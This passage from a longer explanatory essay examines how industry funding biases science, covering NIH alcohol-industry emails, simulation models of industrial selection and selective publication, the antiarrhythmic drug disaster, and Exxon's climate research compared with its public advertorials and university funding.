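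In December 2018 the NIH issued stricter rules for accepting outside money. Officials must now consider the risk to the agency's reputation, based on factors such as the donor's mission and the size of the gift. Collins reported that three people no longer worked at the NIH. Dynomight found no sign that Harvard or the hospital had investigated Mukamal.

### The alcohol institute's other emails

Undark's *A Major Industry-Funded Alcohol Study Was Compromised* (2018) argued that such conflicts are probably common and that these researchers "just happened to get caught". One scandal can't show how common they are, but this one prompted a closer look at the institute involved.

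Mitchell and McCambridge (2023), in *Interactions Between the U.S. National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*, used freedom of information requests to obtain 4,784 pages of emails between three of the institute's leaders and drinks companies or trade groups. They excluded exchanges that concerned only the cancelled trial. In the remaining emails, from 2013 to 2020, they identified 43 staff who had dealt with 15 industry bodies or discussed those dealings internally.

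Many of the exchanges were routine, such as sending published papers or agreeing to meet, but others were harder to justify. In 2013 a senior official told a Diageo representative how to object to the likely choice for the institute's next director. The following year Diageo complained about "Drinking Lives Away", the working title of a report on alcohol by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. An official replied that one of the report's main authors was letting the official choose a new title, and asked the company for ideas. In a 2015 email to two drinks executives, the sender reported gathering evidence against the "public health model", which aims to reduce drinking across the whole population.

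The institute did not always cooperate with the industry. In 2018 its staff rejected a trade group's request to contribute to a public website about drinking. In 2017 the director had advised colleagues not to attend a meeting with the same group, although his stated worry was that critics might "dig it up later".

Mitchell and McCambridge acknowledge that emails from three people are an incomplete record and cannot show how much the industry affected the institute's decisions. Officials who already believed that moderate drinking was healthy, a view the institute had supported since at least 1992, might have written much the same things without prompting. Two other sets of emails come closer to showing an effect. According to Scientific American, several employees discussed in 2014 not telling NIH administrators, unless asked, about a new paper that found moderate drinking harmful. The Scientist's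 *NIH Turned Down Investigators Who Provoked Ire from Alcohol Industry* describes an exchange in which the director promised a drinks executive not to fund the kind of research that had linked alcohol advertising to teenage drinking.

### Moderate drinking in 2026

Scientists still disagree about whether a daily drink helps the heart, as *Three decades of the Mediterranean diet pyramid* describes. Large studies that follow drinkers over time, including the cohort studies whose funding McCambridge and Hartwell examined, tend to find less cardiovascular disease among moderate drinkers. Several genetic studies, which compare people whose genes incline them to drink more or less, do not find this. Their method should avoid confusing the effects of alcohol with those of money, exercise or earlier illness.

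Both methods have weaknesses. *The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* points out that genetic studies ignore drinking patterns, such as whether people have wine with meals or drink it all on Saturday night, and that a gene may affect health in ways other than through drinking. Cohort studies may adjust poorly for smoking. Some now compare moderate drinkers only with people who have never drunk, which keeps former drinkers out of the comparison group but doesn't account for other differences in how the two groups live.

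Official advice on drinking has become more cautious even without a trial. In 2016 the UK concluded that only women aged 55 and over might benefit from drinking, and it lowered its guideline for men to match the one for women. The US dietary guidelines published in January 2026 advise adults to drink less for better health and no longer give a daily limit.

*A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* describes UNATI, a current University of Navarra trial meant to provide better evidence with public funding from the European Research Council. The researchers plan to enrol more than 10,000 Spanish adults, men aged 50 to 70 and women aged 55 to 75, who have between 3 and 40 drinks a week. For four years, they will advise half to stop drinking and the other half to drink moderately in a Mediterranean pattern. Since all the participants already drink,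 the trial cannot show whether abstainers should start.

No drinks company funds UNATI, but its design still needs scrutiny. It follows participants for four years, which is even less time for cancers to appear than the cancelled trial allowed. It is also a non-inferiority trial, so it tests whether moderation is worse than stopping by no more than a margin set in advance. If many people assigned to stop keep drinking, the two groups will become more alike, and the trial will be more likely to find moderation no worse.

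## How choosing whom to fund biases a field of honest researchers

The planners of the cancelled drinking trial spent months discussing its design with drinks companies. A company can get favourable research without such talks by finding and funding scientists whose usual methods already suit it, as the sugar industry may have done with Mark Hegsted.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use the term "industrial selection" for the bias that a company creates in a field by choosing which researchers to fund. Suppose ten scientists study a drug. Five use a quick test that the drug usually passes, and five use a slow test that it usually fails. If each publishes one paper a year, the literature is evenly split. If the drug's maker then gives the first five enough money to publish three papers a year each, there will be 15 favourable papers a year and five unfavourable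 ones, even though none of the scientists has changed their mind.

A corrupted researcher changes a method or conclusion to suit the sponsor, perhaps without noticing, so the work should look different after the money arrives. Under industrial selection, researchers keep doing the same work but produce more of it. Both can happen in one field.

Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists who called suspicion of their work "completely irrational" because scientists in companies, government and universities have the same training and often the same mentors. That is a fair answer to a charge of corruption, but industrial selection can bias a field even when all its scientists are honest.

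### The heart-rhythm drugs

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the irregular beats with drugs would prevent some of these deaths. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could make the heart's rhythm worse, and thought that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many people died.

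Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful. They judged the drugs by whether the irregular beats became less frequent. This was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Researchers could measure it in days or weeks, whereas counting deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies looking for academic partners chose Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive", and another argued that researchers should not use Lown's system for grading patients' risk. Researchers who disagreed attended, but the organisers did not have them speak.

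In the early 1980s, suppression of irregular beats became the usual measure, even among researchers without industry funding. According to Holman and Bruner, Morganroth recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. Meanwhile, researchers with views like his published prolifically, wrote textbooks and joined government advisory panels. After Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

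Flecainide, one of the drugs, was approved in 1985 for a dangerous fast heart rhythm, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. Early safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, and in 1987 a government-funded trial began to test whether suppressing irregular beats after a heart attack saved lives.

*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the trial's first results. The investigators recruited 2,309 patients and tried them on flecainide, encainide or moricizine. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to stay on that drug or take a placebo. By the usual measure, then, the drugs had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo. Patients on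 the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated.

The investigators stopped testing both drugs in 1989 and moricizine in 1992. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that such drugs killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. That estimate is much less certain than the trial's result, which applies to people with few or no symptoms after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too broadly to other heart patients.

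Several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, which would be surprising if the companies had corrupted them. Company money was probably not the only reason the idea lasted so long. In the James Lind Library, the British cardiologist John Hampton described a small trial that his team completed in 1980. Nine of the 48 patients who took the rhythm drug lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 who took a placebo. The team had set out to measure heart rhythm, so they attributed the deaths to chance. *The Lancet* and two or three cardiology journals rejected the paper, which was not published until 1993.

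Nobody in this case was protecting a product. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for unrelated commercial reasons, and Hampton blames medical fashion. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, warns against assuming who is to blame when a trial goes unpublished. He adds that doctors kept using rhythm drugs even though reviews of other trials in the late 1980s had already suggested that the drugs were likely to be lethal. Cardiologists might have settled on the quick, cheap measure even if the companies had funded everyone equally. Companies backed one side of an honest disagreement, but we cannot tell from this history how much difference their money made.

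### Twenty simulated researchers

Holman and Bruner adapted a computer model from work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman to test whether selection alone could mislead a field. Simulated researchers choose between a drug and no drug. Patients do slightly better without the drug, but the researchers don't know this.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Researchers | 20 |
| True success rate without the drug | 0.50 |
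| True success rate with the drug | 0.45 |
| Trials each researcher runs per round, before industry funding | 50 to 100 |
| Apparent success rate of the drug needed for funding | Above 0.48 |
| Extra trials per round for each funded researcher | 20 or 100 |
| Chance per round that one researcher leaves | 0.02 |

In each round, researchers try whichever treatment they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They ignore who paid them when revising their beliefs.

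The researchers use different methods, so two of them can record different success rates for the same drug. One might count the suppression of irregular heartbeats as success, while the other counts survival. In the model, each researcher's methods produce their own success rate for each treatment, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. The company funds anyone whose methods make the drug's success rate look at least 0.03 higher than it is. Those methods may still show that the drug is worse than no treatment, with a success rate of 0.48 compared with 0.50.

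The company can have an effect only if the researchers' methods vary. If everyone used identical methods, nobody would pass the threshold. About three of the 20 researchers would pass if the standard deviation of the bell curve were 0.03, and about six if it were 0.06.

Funding has an immediate effect because a researcher who runs more trials supplies more of the evidence that colleagues see. It also has a slower effect through training. When a researcher leaves, a newcomer arrives with random beliefs but copies the methods of someone already in the field. Each researcher's chance of being copied equals their share of all the trials.

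Suppose 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 trials a round. Each has a 1 in 19 chance, about 5%, of training the newcomer. If company money lets one of them run 100 more trials, that researcher's chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or about 11%.

With three funded researchers instead of one, the chance that a newcomer copies a funded researcher rises from 16% to 30%. A newcomer who does so will also qualify for company money, becoming the fourth funded researcher. If all four remain when the next vacancy arises, and the rest still run 75 trials each, the chance that the next newcomer copies one of the four is about 38%.

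The simulated field often failed to settle on the better treatment even without industry funding, especially when methods varied widely. Industry funding made failure more likely, and more funding raised the likelihood further. The simulated researchers were honest and indifferent to money by design, so the extra error could come only from the company's choice of whom to fund.

### An independent funder can add to the bias

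Holman and Bruner found that adding a public agency to fund good researchers too made matters worse in their model. The agency supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. Researchers start with between 50 and 100 trials, all equally likely, so half of them qualify without company money. In this version, company money adds 20 trials, so company-funded researchers qualify if they started with more than 55, and 90% of them do. The agency therefore gives a second grant to many researchers the company already funds.

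The simulated agency improved the field's accuracy when it ignored company-funded trials in deciding who qualified. This would be difficult for real agencies. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) points out that they must rely on flawed disclosures, whereas the simulated agency knows which work industry paid for. A scientist might also reasonably object to an agency that disregards good work because of who funded it.

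Something like the double reward did occur in cardiology, where many industry-funded researchers also held grants from the National Institutes of Health. Anyone checking only for misconduct would have found nothing wrong. Whistle-blower protections and the freedom to publish would not have helped either, because nobody had suppressed a finding and critics could speak freely. The agency's reviewers could have judged every application fairly and still strengthened the companies' side.

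### Choosing results as well as researchers

A company can also engage in selective publication, releasing or promoting favourable results from finished research and leaving unfavourable ones unpublished. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two forms of this. In one, a company promotes independent studies that suit it. In the other, it runs its own studies honestly but publishes only the favourable ones.

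Suppose half of patients recover on a company's drug, while 55% recover on a rival treatment. The company can afford to test the rival treatment on 1,000 patients and wants people to think it is worse than the drug. If fewer than half the patients in a study recover, the study will wrongly suggest that the rival treatment is worse, even if the researchers did everything properly.

The chance that exactly *i* of *n* patients recover is C(*n*, *i*) × 0.55^*i* × 0.45^(*n* − *i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patients from *n*. For a study of ten patients, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 recoveries are 0.0003, 0.0042, 0.0229, 0.0746 and 0.1596. They add up to about 0.26, so roughly a quarter of such studies are misleading.

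| Patients per study | Number of studies | Chance that each misleads | Average number of misleading studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |

The company gets about 26 studies it can use by splitting its patients into groups of ten, whereas one large study would almost certainly give it none. On average, only about 35% of patients in those 26 studies recover. Someone who read only these studies would think the rival treatment was much worse than the company's drug, even though every figure was accurate.

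The model adds policymakers, who start out sceptical of the better treatment and learn about it from some of the scientists and from the company. Everyone in the model assumes that the rival treatment's true recovery rate is either 55% or 45%, so the strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the number of recoveries and the number of failures. Ten-patient studies average one more recovery than failures, but the misleading ones among them typically have about three more failures than recoveries.

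If 20 independent scientists each run one ten-patient study, about 5.2 of the studies will mislead on average. The company passes the misleading studies on to policymakers, and together these contain about 16 more failures than recoveries. A policymaker who also hears directly from ten of the scientists gets about ten more recoveries than failures, which is too few to offset the company's 16, and so moves away from the truth. A policymaker who hears from all 20 scientists gets about 20 more recoveries than failures and moves slightly towards the truth.

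This arithmetic counts some studies twice, because the policymaker may hear of them from both the scientist and the company. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this deliberately, reasoning that repetition affects people. When they removed the double counting, the company had less influence but the pattern was similar. In many of their simulations, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

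Hiring more scientists did not always help, because if policymakers still listened to the same number of them, the extra scientists mainly gave the company more misleading results to promote. A long scientific debate could help the company for the same reason. Larger studies gave better protection, as did having policymakers listen to more scientists.

Weatherall and colleagues concluded that promoting other people's results is often more effective than paying for new ones, because it is cheap and readers have less reason to distrust an independent study. It also works well with industrial selection, in which a company funds methods that tend to favour it. This produces more favourable results, and the company then promotes the best of them.

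### A company that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows from the start how favourable each researcher's methods are to it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto called this unrealistic and suspected that it was producing the model's result. Real companies have to guess from researchers' past work, and even the scientists don't know how an experiment will turn out.

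They therefore built a model in which the company starts out ignorant and learns by trial and error. It funds some of 100 scientists and keeps a score for each, becoming more likely to fund a scientist again after a favourable result and less likely after an unfavourable one. Half of its choices are random, since otherwise it might commit too early to a scientist whose results were favourable by luck. The companies that dropped Winkle after his unwelcome findings behaved much like this.

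Over 400 rounds, the simulated company could still prevent scientists from agreeing on the truth, which the model's builders had not expected. When methods varied widely, the company could lead them to agree on the wrong answer. A second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect, and when that funder acted alone, every scientist shown in the published runs ended up with the correct belief. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that agencies consider awarding some grants by lottery, usually after a quality check.

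The new model supports the original finding but doesn't replicate it, because it changes other assumptions besides what the company knows. In the model, scientists do research only when funded, so a company that is the sole funder controls all the new evidence, which was never the case in cardiology. The random funder can also support as many scientists as it likes, which no public agency can afford to do.

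### How far to trust the models

*What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (Frey and Seselja, 2018) argues that simulations this simple tell us little about real science until researchers have checked whether the results hold under different assumptions. Weatherall and colleagues reject that view for their own model, arguing that the tobacco companies' documents show that real firms used these strategies, and that the model helps explain how the strategies could have worked.

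That defence is reasonable for the mechanism, but it cannot support an estimate of the effect's size. Holman and Bruner chose the success rates, the funding threshold and the number of extra trials rather than measuring them in cardiology. Their largest grant at least doubles a researcher's output. Their researchers also accept one another's results at face value, whereas real cardiologists argued about which measure to use. Nobody in the model can run a large trial that counts deaths, as the US government eventually did.

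The models are more useful for testing a general claim. *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* presents Holman and Bruner's model as a counterexample to the belief that industry funding biases science by corrupting researchers. Even with invented numbers, one coherent model is enough to show that funding can bias a field without corrupting its researchers. Ethics training and disclosure therefore cannot be complete remedies, since both mainly target individuals.

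More realistic models may narrow the gap. *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) simulated scientists who reason and argue in a less simplified way. In one version, industry steered them towards experiments unlikely to teach them much, and in another it shared only misleading results from private research. Schöppl concluded that industry influence remained a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

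Measuring industrial selection in a real field would require recording researchers' methods before any company funded them, then tracking who received money, who gained influence and whose students adopted which methods. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies may be shaping tech research, as drug companies shaped cardiology, because the academics they select can become editors and reviewers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) provides some of the missing data by examining how far companies concentrate their support on particular researchers.

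## Oil companies' climate research, public denial and university funding

Critics have accused the oil company Exxon of paying for good climate research and letting its scientists publish it while telling the public something different. When they say "Exxon knew", they may mean that the company understood how fossil fuels would warm the planet, that it hid what it understood, or that it contradicted its own research in public. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could hide its findings without saying anything false, or publish them in scientific journals while denying them in its advertisements.

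### What Exxon's scientists expected

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed the executives a climate scientist's graph, published four months earlier, which suggested that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon soon began its own research. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) describes three major projects that the company's research arm ran from about 1979 to 1982.

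Exxon did the work partly because its managers wanted to understand carbon dioxide, since governments might one day limit the use of fossil fuels. In a 1978 memo asking for a scientific team, staff also predicted "great public relations value". In 1982 they wrote that the research helped give Exxon "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area". The company ended the projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts. It kept publishing, and Haroon Kheshgi, a scientist who joined in 1986, co-authored 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes examined.

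Exxon's scientists expected warming before anyone had clearly detected it. In a 1979 study, they wrote that, according to the most widely held theory, burning fossil fuels would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but they warned that climate models were very uncertain. In a 1982 briefing, they estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They said there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet and that they were unlikely to detect any before 1995.

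Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's projections were. They searched the 72 publications and 32 internal documents for projections that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them. They found 16, in 12 documents: seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. They compared each projection's warming trend with the measured trend from the year of publication to 2019, or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They counted a projection as accurate if uncertainty could explain the gap between the two trends, meaning that the gap's 95% confidence interval included zero.

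A forecaster can get the temperature right by luck, by assuming too much carbon dioxide and too little warming from it. Supran and colleagues therefore ran a second test that allowed for this. They used a standard formula for the extra heat that carbon dioxide traps, in watts per square metre:

extra heat = 5.35 × ln(final concentration ÷ starting concentration)

Doubling the carbon dioxide concentration adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of heat. The warming per doubling that a forecast implies is its projected warming multiplied by 3.7 and divided by the extra heat from its projected rise in concentration. For example, two forecasts might both project 0.6°C of warming from a starting concentration of 340 parts per million. If the first has the concentration rising to 410, the extra heat is 1.0 and the implied warming is about 2.2°C per doubling. If the second has it rising to 480, the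 extra heat is about 1.8 and the implied warming is only 1.2°C per doubling.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the temperature test and 12 passed the adjusted test. Some of the 16 were high, middle and low versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12 passed the temperature test and nine passed the adjusted test. The published range of 63% to 83% runs from the lowest of these pass rates (ten of 16) to the highest (ten of 12).

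A vague forecast can pass such tests easily because its wide error bars cover almost any outcome. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, for which 100% means perfect agreement with the measurements and a negative score means a worse forecast than assuming no warming.

| | Reported by Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16 | 18 |
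| Period | 1977 to 2003 | 1970 to 2007 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score, temperature test | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill score, adjusted test | 67% | 69% |

Two projections appear in both columns, but leaving them out barely changes the company's averages. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of their 16 projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from published research.

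This is strong evidence that Exxon knew about as much as climate scientists elsewhere did, but not that it had made a secret discovery. An executive in 1982 could not have known how accurate the forecasts would prove, and the difference between 1.3 and 3.1°C matters a great deal. But company scientists never suggested that there would be no human-caused warming. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when this warming would become detectable, and their middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

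### What the company told newspaper readers

In their 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared what Exxon, Mobil and the merged company ExxonMobil had written for different audiences. Their 187 documents included 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from *The New York Times*. One researcher classified every document by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused. Both then classified a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

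They did not count early doubts against the company. They accepted doubt that the planet was warming until 1990, when the IPCC concluded that it was, and doubt that humans were the cause until 1995, when the IPCC concluded that they were.

| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Classed as acknowledging human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
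| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. In one of these, published in 1997 before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions, Mobil wrote, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play." In 2000 ExxonMobil printed a graph of past sea temperatures under the title "Unsettled Science". Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who had produced the data, called this use of his data "very misleading" because the measurements came from one part of the Atlantic and did not represent the whole planet.

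The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for early doubt. Without that allowance, only three of the 18 documents acknowledged human-caused warming and expressed no doubt about it, while 11 expressed both acknowledgment and doubt, and four expressed only doubt. This weakens the popular belief that executives were privately certain. It weakens the contrast with the advertorials less, since 14 of the 18 internal documents at least partly acknowledged human-caused warming, compared with five of the 26 advertorials.

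The documents also date from different periods, with all but two of the internal ones written before the IPCC's 1990 report and the advertorials running from 1989 to 2004. But the evidence for human-caused warming grew stronger over that time, so an honest company should have expressed less doubt in the advertorials than in the earlier internal documents. Company scientists were also publishing papers that contradicted the advertorials while the advertorials were running.

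Few people would have noticed, because half of the peer-reviewed publications had 21 citations or fewer and many were in journals that only academic libraries bought. The newspaper had millions of readers, and each advertorial cost the company roughly $31,000 in 2016 dollars.

### ExxonMobil's reply

After journalists published some of the internal documents in 2015, ExxonMobil said that it had researched the climate openly for nearly 40 years, and that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and helped write the IPCC's reports. The company accused activists of picking out statements that made its early findings look definite, and said its researchers had recognised that the science was still developing.

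Exxon's scientific publications are a good answer to the charge of concealment. Supran and Oreskes accept this, and concluded that the company had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it. But the publications are also some of the best evidence that Exxon knew about climate change, and they don't show whether the company contradicted its scientists in public.

ExxonMobil responded to the 2017 study's charge by saying that its statements "have been consistent with our understanding of climate science". That is hard to reconcile with what its chief executives said. In 1999 Lee Raymond dismissed climate projections as based on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were not good enough to predict the difference between carbon dioxide reaching 450 and 600 parts per million. Exxon's own 1982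 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. Raymond and Tillerson may have honestly distrusted their scientists' models, but they gave the public little idea of what those models had shown.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, later published a criticism of the study, objecting that it covered less than 3% of the companies' advertorials in *The New York Times* and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which merged only in 1999. In their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes explained that most of the other advertorials had nothing to do with climate. They had since examined 1,448 advertorials and said the results strengthened their conclusion.

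The point about the merger is more serious, because Exxon did much of the early research while Mobil placed the advertorials of the 1990s, and Exxon's research does not show what Mobil's executives knew. Supran and Oreskes answered with a 1983 Mobil report that described how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on their use. The report also stressed how uncertain the effects were. Mobil therefore knew about the risk, but the evidence that it knew as much as Exxon is weaker.

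ExxonMobil also questions its critics' motives. Its *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes a coordinated campaign in which Rockefeller charities paid for journalism and academic reports and encouraged state officials to investigate. The Rockefeller Family Fund did help pay for the 2017 study, as the published paper disclosed. Oreskes had already said in 2015 that Exxon misled the public, and both she and Supran have given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies. These are real conflicts of interest, but they matter less because the documents are public and anyone can check the quotations. ExxonMobil had its own conflict when it hired an academic, Kimberly Neuendorf, to write a critique of the study. Supran and Oreskes point out that Swarup cited her work without saying that the company had paid for it.

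### The lawsuits

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate change, often accusing them of misleading the public about dangers the companies understood. In the most important current case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and Suncor Energy in 2018. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December. According to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026), the decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead.

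Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit* reports the companies' argument that letting the case proceed would allow juries to make energy policy. Drugmand (2026) wrote in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments, but Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, called the outcome an open question. The court is considering whether the lawsuit can continue, so a ruling for either side would not establish whether the companies told the truth.

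The ruling could still affect what outsiders learn, because plaintiffs may be able to obtain many more internal documents if the climate cases go ahead. Supran and colleagues knew of only 32 public internal documents from ExxonMobil about global warming, too few to rule out that the company concealed other research. By contrast, lawsuits made millions of tobacco industry documents public.

### Oil money at universities

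ExxonMobil also defended its record in 2015 by pointing to climate research it had helped fund at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. A 2003 ExxonMobil advertorial carried Stanford's seal and the signature of Lynn Orr, a professor there who directed an energy project that the company funded. Orr acknowledged in it that humans were changing the atmosphere, so the advertorial associated ExxonMobil with respected science without using Stanford's name to support denial.

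Supran and other researchers from six universities published the first review of research on fossil fuel companies' ties to higher education in September 2024. They identified 14 peer-reviewed papers and 21 reports by civil society groups, Common Dreams reported. They also searched about 14,000 peer-reviewed articles on conflicts of interest, bias and research funding, and only seven discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. Hardly anyone has tried to measure a funding effect in energy research, whereas medical researchers can sort thousands of trials by sponsor.

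Most of the evidence the reviewers collected concerns ties between oil companies and universities. BP gave between $2.1 million and $2.6 million to a Princeton climate programme from 2012 to 2017. In a 2017 memo, a public relations firm working with BP described the partnership as "authenticating BP's commitment to low carbon". The memo shows how BP could benefit from the partnership, but not whether the funding changed any Princeton scientist's conclusions.

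Another of the reviewers' examples, which comes closer to a research finding, is a 2011 study by researchers at MIT's Energy Initiative, some with industry links. The study helped persuade policymakers to treat natural gas as a "bridge" to cleaner energy, and gas companies plainly gained from this conclusion. Its lead author, Ernest Moniz, became US Secretary of Energy two years later. Estimates of methane leaks from gas production have since improved, largely thanks to satellites, and have made gas look worse for the climate. An independent researcher in 2011, without these newer estimates, might therefore have favoured gas too.

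Jennie Stephens, one of the reviewers, told *The Guardian* that universities do very little research on how to phase out fossil fuels. If company money is part of the reason, it may mainly affect which questions researchers ask, as it did at the Council for Tobacco Research. Governments' funding choices could also explain the gap.

Attempts to measure this funding have similar limits. The Australia Institute's *Fossil-fuelled universities* reports that 26 of Australia's 37 public universities take money from fossil fuel companies. *A Billion Little Lies*, published in April 2026 by CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, puts the industry's spending on universities at more than $1 billion since 2010. That would average over $60 million a year, but CAAD does not explain how the total was calculated.

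CAAD was publicising a study in the journal *Climatic Change* that compared news coverage of fossil fuel funding with 39 university policies in the US and UK. Only three of the policies explicitly mentioned the fossil fuel industry. The researchers suggested that universities could ban the industry's money or adopt common rules that also cover charities whose wealth came from fossil fuels. They didn't test whether universities with stricter rules produce different research.

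### How energy centres write about natural gas

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) tried to measure whether researchers write differently when their centres depend more on fossil fuel companies. They collected reports from 26 university energy centres in the US, UK and Canada and sorted the centres by that dependence. Those at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received particularly large donations. A program called VADER then scored the emotional tone of 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned an energy source.

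The heavily funded centres wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable sources such as wind and hydropower. Centres that depended less on the industry wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. The heavily funded centres were also more positive in sentences that named their own donors. Readers often could not tell who those donors were, since only 23% of reports from the Columbia, MIT and Stanford centres between 2009 and 2020 explicitly acknowledged their funding.

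Two other Columbia academics, Bordoff and Heal (2025), strongly disputed the result in *Comments on Almond et al*. They objected that VADER measures the tone of a whole sentence, not the writer's attitude to gas. They said it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They asked ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from the Columbia centre's reports. It rated most of them neutral and 24% positive, whereas VADER rated 68% positive.

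They also found that about a third of these "sentences" were page headers, equations, figure labels and other stray text from converted files. The second most positive passage was a list of footnotes about Chinese gas imports.

Bordoff has a conflict of interest because he works at the centre he is defending, but readers can check these examples. The examples make the size of the reported difference very doubtful, but they don't prove that the difference is false, because Bordoff and Heal applied ChatGPT only to Columbia's reports. If VADER overstates positive feeling about gas equally at every centre, a difference between centres could remain. Almond and colleagues also report that the funded centres were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, which promotes it. This could mean that the centres sound like lobbyists, or that VADER cannot distinguish promotion from ordinary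 technical writing.

Bordoff and Heal's objection to the comparison itself is harder to answer. Columbia's centre studies markets and foreign policy as well as climate change, while several of the less dependent centres concentrate on climate and sustainability. Someone writing about Russia cutting off Europe's gas will discuss gas differently from someone measuring methane leaks, whoever pays them. Some results also weigh against donor influence as the explanation. The less dependent centres wrote more positively about gas than about wind, and they were more favourable towards oil than the heavily funded centres, even though most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas.

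Almond and colleagues acknowledge that their paper provides no causal evidence, according to *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025), a longer critique from the Columbia centre. Even a reliable difference in tone could come from industrial selection, if gas companies give money to centres that already favour gas. The Columbia centre says its donations are mostly for general use, which makes direct control over a report less likely but would not prevent such selection. A better study would compare a centre's reports on the same subject from before and after it took the money, and have people who did not know the source judge what each report recommended.

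## Facebook's internal research on Instagram and teenagers

Exxon's scientists published much of their climate research, so outsiders could compare it with the company's advertisements. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, spent several years studying how its photo-sharing app, Instagram, affected teenagers, but the public learned most of the findings through a leak. The company did this research in-house and controlled every stage of it.

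### What the researchers did

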